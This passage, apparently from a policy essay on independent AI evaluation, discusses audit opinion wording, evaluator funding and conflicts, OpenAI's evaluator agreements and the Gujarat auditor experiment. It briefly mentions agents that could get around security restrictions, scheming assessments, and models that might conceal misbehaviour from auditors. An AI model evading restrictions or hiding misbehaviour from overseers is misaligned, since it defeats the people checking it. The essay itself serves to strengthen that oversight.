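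The report is strong evidence of what the agents did but much weaker evidence of why they were inclined to do it. METR later proposed that a full investigation examine whether particular training runs had encouraged the behaviour and whether the developer's countermeasures would work, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. METR acknowledges that this could take weeks or months, and says narrower investigations can give the public the basic facts sooner.

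### Repairs that no outsider has checked

Developers often answer a bad finding by saying that they have fixed the problem. CNA reports that in the summer pilot at OpenAI, METR and Redwood found a possible way for the company's Codex agents to get around security restrictions and act with their users' full permissions. OpenAI told them that it had since patched all vulnerabilities affecting its "production safeguards". That wording could exclude faults in experimental systems, and the evaluators had not verified the patches.

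Britain's AISI had a similar problem with GPT-5.5. OpenAI said it had addressed a weakness in the model's safeguards, and that its own external red-teaming campaigns had confirmed the launch version blocked all verified high-severity attacks of that kind. But Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI could not properly test the final version. A reader could reasonably conclude that the weakness was real, but would have only OpenAI's account of the fix.

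OpenAI wants time to make such repairs before a report comes out. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes this as one of seven principles that the company published for outside assessors in September, along with four areas. The request is reasonable, but if the auditor doesn't use the delay to retest the fault, the public gets an older report with only the developer's reassurance added.

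### How auditors word a conclusion

Financial auditors have standard terms for reporting that their evidence is incomplete. Under International Standard on Auditing 705, an auditor who can't get enough evidence gives a qualified opinion if the gap could be important but affects a limited part of the accounts. This opinion is favourable except for the part in question. If the gap could undermine the accounts as a whole, the auditor gives a disclaimer, which means no opinion. An adverse opinion, by contrast, means the auditor has enough evidence to show that the accounts are seriously wrong.

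The same terms would suit an audit of a developer's promise to monitor all internal use of its models. In this invented example, the developer has ten computing clusters.

| Opinion | What the auditor could establish | Possible wording |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | Complete logs from all ten clusters and no significant gaps | "The developer monitored all internal use." |
| Qualified | Complete logs from nine; no access to one small cluster | "Except for the tenth cluster, which we could not examine, the developer monitored all internal use." |
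| Disclaimer | Logs from only two | "We could not obtain enough evidence, so we express no conclusion." |
| Adverse | Records from all ten, six of which had no monitoring | "The developer did not monitor all internal use." |

A developer that expects an adverse opinion might prefer to withhold the logs and get a disclaimer. Accounting rules make this harder in financial audits. If a client restricts the work after it has begun, the auditor must ask it to lift the restriction and, if it refuses, tell the people who oversee management. If the missing evidence could undermine the whole opinion, the auditor should resign where practical. AI evaluators have no such obligations, and an evaluator that resigned might not be free to say why.

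Evaluators of AI models usually write their conclusions in ordinary prose, which can be harder to interpret. Apollo Research wrote in the summary on its *Scheming research* page that it "did not find evidence" that GPT-5.6 Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the comparison models. Scheming means covertly pursuing aims that the developer didn't intend. Apollo's statement would still be true if all the models were dangerous, or if the new one were slightly riskier than the others. Apollo worded it carefully, but a hurried reader could easily take it to mean that the model is safe.

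The phrase "did not find evidence" also means more when the auditor has looked harder. Accountants who check non-financial claims, such as a company's carbon emissions, use a standard called ISAE 3000, which has two levels of assurance. After thorough work, they can give "reasonable assurance" and state that the claim is correct. After lighter work, they can give only "limited assurance", typically by writing that nothing has come to their attention to suggest that the claim is wrong.

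The difference can be large. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that a developer's monitoring has a serious fault, and that the auditor would find such a fault with probability *d* and never raises a false alarm. After a clean report, the chance of a fault is

0.3(1 − *d*) / [0.3(1 − *d*) + 0.7].

If there is a 30% chance that a system has a serious fault, and an audit has a 20% chance of detecting such a fault, then finding nothing lowers the chance of a fault to about 26%. If a more thorough audit has a 95% chance of detecting it, finding nothing lowers the chance to about 2%. Both auditors could truthfully write that they found no evidence of a serious fault, but only the more thorough one could add that it would probably have found a fault if there had been one.

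Auditors can estimate *d* by testing themselves. Before an auditor searches thousands of transcripts for misbehaviour, a colleague could hide ten examples among them. If the auditor finds all ten, it can be 95% confident that its method catches at least 74% of examples like those. Real misbehaviour may be harder to spot than anything a colleague invents, especially if a model is trying to conceal it, so 74% is best treated as optimistic. Still, a finding of no real misbehaviour is much more informative when the auditor also reports that it found all ten planted examples.

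### The evaluators' minimum conditions

In December 2025, the expert reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's index judged that AI companies' external reviews were not truly independent. Nine months later, AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter with five conditions for credible embedded evaluation. The letter cites the AEF-1 standard as an example of how to make such conditions more formal, and names METR, SecureBio and Transluce as early adopters.

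AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, requires evaluators to publish and follow a conflict-of-interest policy, as Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* explains. Transluce will also use the standard to document the conditions of its pilot at OpenAI. But a reference to AEF-1 doesn't mean that the conditions were good, as SecureBio's disclosure about its short test of Astra showed.

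OpenAI's November 2026 agreements meet the letter's conditions only in part, and public documents leave a lot unanswered.

| Condition in the letter | What is known of OpenAI's agreements | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Independence: editorial control, no other significant business with the developer, and no payment that depends on findings | Transluce has editorial control, subject to redactions, and takes no payment; METR's standard policy is to take none | Whether OpenAI pays Apollo or Goodfire, or has other business with them |
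| Differing views: several organisations across a range of risks, free to report disagreements | Four organisations, mostly working on alignment and safeguards | Whether they may publish disagreements with each other or with OpenAI's staff |
| Transparency: limited non-disclosure agreements, direct contact with the board, and narrow, temporary redactions | Apollo and Transluce can describe their conditions; Transluce can go to the OpenAI Foundation board's safety committee | The full terms for METR and Goodfire, and whether any redactions expire |
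| Protection from retaliation, including lawsuits and loss of funding | OpenAI's published list of protocols has no heading for this | Whether the contracts protect assessors |
| Access equivalent to that of highly privileged employees | Not met, by Transluce's own account | How often OpenAI will refuse requests for more |

The clearest conflict with the transparency condition concerns unreleased models. Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but the agreement bars it from publishing results about such models. The letter would allow only temporary redactions to protect intellectual property, customers' data, privacy, security or public safety, and a ban on publishing results about a whole category of models goes well beyond that.

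The safety committee will receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings, so the ban doesn't hide them from everyone. But if Transluce finds that OpenAI's alignment tests work well on a released model and badly on an internal one, the public report could accurately describe the good result and omit the bad one. The public report is therefore evidence about released models only, which is a serious limitation after an attack in which an unreleased model took part.

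Goodfire's independence is also hard to judge. According to Mowshowitz, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence. Still, a company has some reason to stay on good terms with a possible buyer, so readers of Goodfire's findings should know about OpenAI's interest.

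Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, objects that the company could dictate different terms to each assessor. Some variation makes sense because the assessors do different jobs. But it makes their reports harder to compare, and readers who know Apollo's terms can't assume that they apply to METR.

Some of the letter's signatories also have an interest in its proposals. They include Transluce's chief executive and a member of METR's policy staff, whose organisations would presumably get more work if every developer embedded evaluators. The independence condition would also exclude Accenture, which competes for that work and has other business with Anthropic. Accounting and security firms have similar interests when they call for accredited auditors and formal standards, since they already sell accredited assurance. These proposals may still be good. A useful test is whether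 a rule would help readers even if a competitor of the firm proposing it got the contract.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The best evidence on auditors' incentives comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, which required many polluting plants to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a different system in a two-year experiment with 473 plants, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

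About half the plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Separate technical teams revisited some of the plants and repeated the measurements. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

Under the old system, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a common air pollutant, when the true figure was 59%. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, which suggests that incentives mattered more than their character. Plants audited under the new system also reduced their pollution.

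The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, central payment or the repeated measurements. Measuring smoke from a chimney twice is also much easier than repeating an investigation of a training run. And the plants had to accept an audit, whereas an AI developer that disliked a randomly assigned auditor could decline, at least where audits remain voluntary.

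Evaluators of AI developers currently get their money and resources in several ways.

- Fees. Anthropic pays Accenture directly. Fees can support a large team, but they also give the auditor a reason to please the client. Transluce allows itself to accept them if it discloses them, though it had carried out no paid evaluations by November 2026.
- Free computing. METR accepts credits, and OpenAI is covering Transluce's computing costs during its pilot. This mostly pays for better tests, but the developer can stop providing it.
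- Donations. In 2025, Transluce received 6% of its revenue from OpenAI employees and 32% from Anthropic employees, as personal gifts without restrictions. It received nothing from the companies themselves.
- Public money. Governments pay for AISI and CAISI, which protects them from a developer's displeasure but not from a change of government.

An evaluator that refuses fees can still depend financially on the industry. More than a third of Transluce's revenue came from people who worked at two of the companies it might evaluate, and much of their wealth presumably depends on how well those companies do. Transluce reduces the risk by publishing the figures and by barring anyone with a significant financial interest in a developer from evaluating that developer's systems.

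A common objection to stricter rules is that there isn't enough independent money, and it has some merit. One short investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 of computing credits, so five like it would need about $2 million before salaries. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in embedded evaluation over five years, an average of at least $200 million a year, which few charities could match.

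Independent funding could come from developers as well as charities. Developers could pay into a common fund, as Anthropic has suggested they eventually should, and let someone else distribute the money. If each of the six signatories of the White House Accord contributed $20 million a year, the fund would receive $120 million a year. Developers would still be paying for the audits, but none of them could reward or punish a particular auditor. Whoever ran the fund would also need to be independent, or developers could still influence auditors through it.

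Purely random assignment probably wouldn't work while there are only a few dozen evaluators and their skills differ. An organisation that studies biological weapons can't replace one that studies monitoring software. The fund could instead draw up a list of qualified auditors for each job, let the developer reject one or two for security reasons, and choose at random from the rest. The report would state how many auditors the developer rejected.

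Developers and auditors could adopt repeated checks without waiting for any fund. For example, an auditor could examine 60 randomly chosen jobs, knowing from the start that a second organisation would re-examine six of them, also chosen at random. Six jobs would be too few to catch an occasional error, but if the auditor had wrongly passed half of the 60, the second organisation would have about a 99% chance of picking at least one of those.
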